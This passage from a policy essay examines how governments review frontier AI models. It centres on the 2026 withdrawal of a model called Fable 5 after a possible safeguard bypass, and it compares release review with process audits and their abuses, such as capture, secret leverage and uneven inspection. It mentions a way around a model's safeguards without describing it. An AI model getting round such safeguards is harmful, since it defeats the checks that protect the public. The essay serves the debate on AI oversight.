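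| If someone finds a way past the safeguards on a model with Mythos-level abilities, the company must withdraw it until officials know how far the method reaches. | Must go | Could stay |

The third rule would justify treating Anthropic differently, and it would have applied to any rival with an equally capable model. If Lutnick had published such a rule, people could have checked whether he followed it. Without one, they can't tell a sound security decision from a favour or a punishment. That also hurts officials who acted in good faith.

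Reviewing models one at a time doesn't require this secrecy. The FDA judges drugs individually, but it applies a public legal standard, has target dates for its decisions, and can be challenged in court. Leverage, however, is inherent in case-by-case review. Whoever can stop a particular product can choose which company to stop and when, and with only a few frontier developers, any decision can easily help one at the expense of another.

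Courts offered little protection in June. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5, asked a federal judge on June 23 to strike down the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the suit once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the judge never ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

Congress could repeat this weakness with the FRONTIER Act. An 18-day order would fit within the act's 45-day provisional period, so it could end before a judge considered any objection except a constitutional one. By contrast, under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an order issued on June 12 would have lapsed on June 15 unless the government went to court.

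### Abuses of process review

Process review can also be secretive and coercive. Bank examiners' ratings are confidential, so the public can't easily see how examiners use them. In 2016 the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, reported that the agency's officials had pressed three banks, first with persuasion and then with threats, to stop lending against customers' expected tax refunds. The loans were legal, and examinations had found little evidence that they harmed the banks. An AI examiner could similarly use a poor rating to make a company change its models' political answers, without blocking a release.

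Private examiners have a different incentive, because a company that pays its auditor can replace one it dislikes. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. When factories chose and paid their auditors, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded a limit on particle pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment combined several reforms, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. An auditor's opinion of a safety culture would also be harder to recheck than a smokestack reading.

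Staff who hope to work for a developer may go easy on it, whichever form of review they carry out. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that government lawyers who later joined law firms had generally been tougher in their financial fraud cases, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. A ban on moving to developers could also deter the people who understand frontier models best. A waiting period before examiners join a company they have examined would deter fewer of them.

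Large developers might welcome expensive procedures, for the reason Stigler gave. An audit system that costs $10 million a year would take about 0.03% of revenue at a company with $30 billion in sales, but 10% at a company with $100 million. Release reviews also cost money, but a company that releases one model a year pays for only one review, while it needs the whole audit system however little it releases. Lighter duties for smaller companies would help, as long as a small company with a dangerous model still faced strict ones.

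An unfriendly examiner can also keep looking until she finds a defect. Suppose a company keeps thousands of decision records and 1% of them are defective. An examiner who reads 10 at random has about a 10% chance of finding a defective one, and if she reads 300, the chance is about 95%. Two equally careful companies could get very different reports because officials searched one harder. Outsiders might not notice this kind of favouritism for years, whereas customers noticed the withdrawal of Fable 5 at once.

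### Safeguards for each abuse

Several safeguards would work under either form of review, while others address only one:

| Abuse | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| An official trades an approval for an unrelated concession | Allow only conditions that reduce the stated danger, and record every request to a company |
| An official singles out one company's model | Publish the criterion, and run the same test on comparable models |
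| An official threatens a long delay | Set a short deadline, after which the government must persuade a judge |
| An official withdraws an order before a court can rule | Let the court rule anyway if officials could issue a similar order again |
| A company's auditor protects its client | Have the regulator assign the auditor, pay from a common fund and recheck some of the work |
| An examiner favours a future employer | Require a waiting period and disclose later jobs |
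| Large companies use paperwork to keep out rivals | Scale routine duties to a company's size and keep strict duties for dangerous models |
| An examiner searches one company harder than others | Choose records at random and publish the inspection rate for each company |

These measures have drawbacks. A judge can't decide a technical case within days without expert help, and officials may not have time to test comparable models in an emergency. They could stop the first model immediately and test the others during the following week. Deadlines protect a company only if a missed deadline counts against the government. Otherwise an official can delay the company by doing nothing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing of weights to include the constitutional protections for speech, such as prompt decisions, even though courts haven't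 decided whether weights are speech.

Officials should keep some security information secret, such as a working way around a model's safeguards or the exact questions in a classified test. But they could show it to a judge in private and still publish the rule they applied, the kind of danger they found and the date by which they would reconsider. For Fable 5, they could have said that they had found a possible way past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and that they would report on the extent of the bypass within two weeks.
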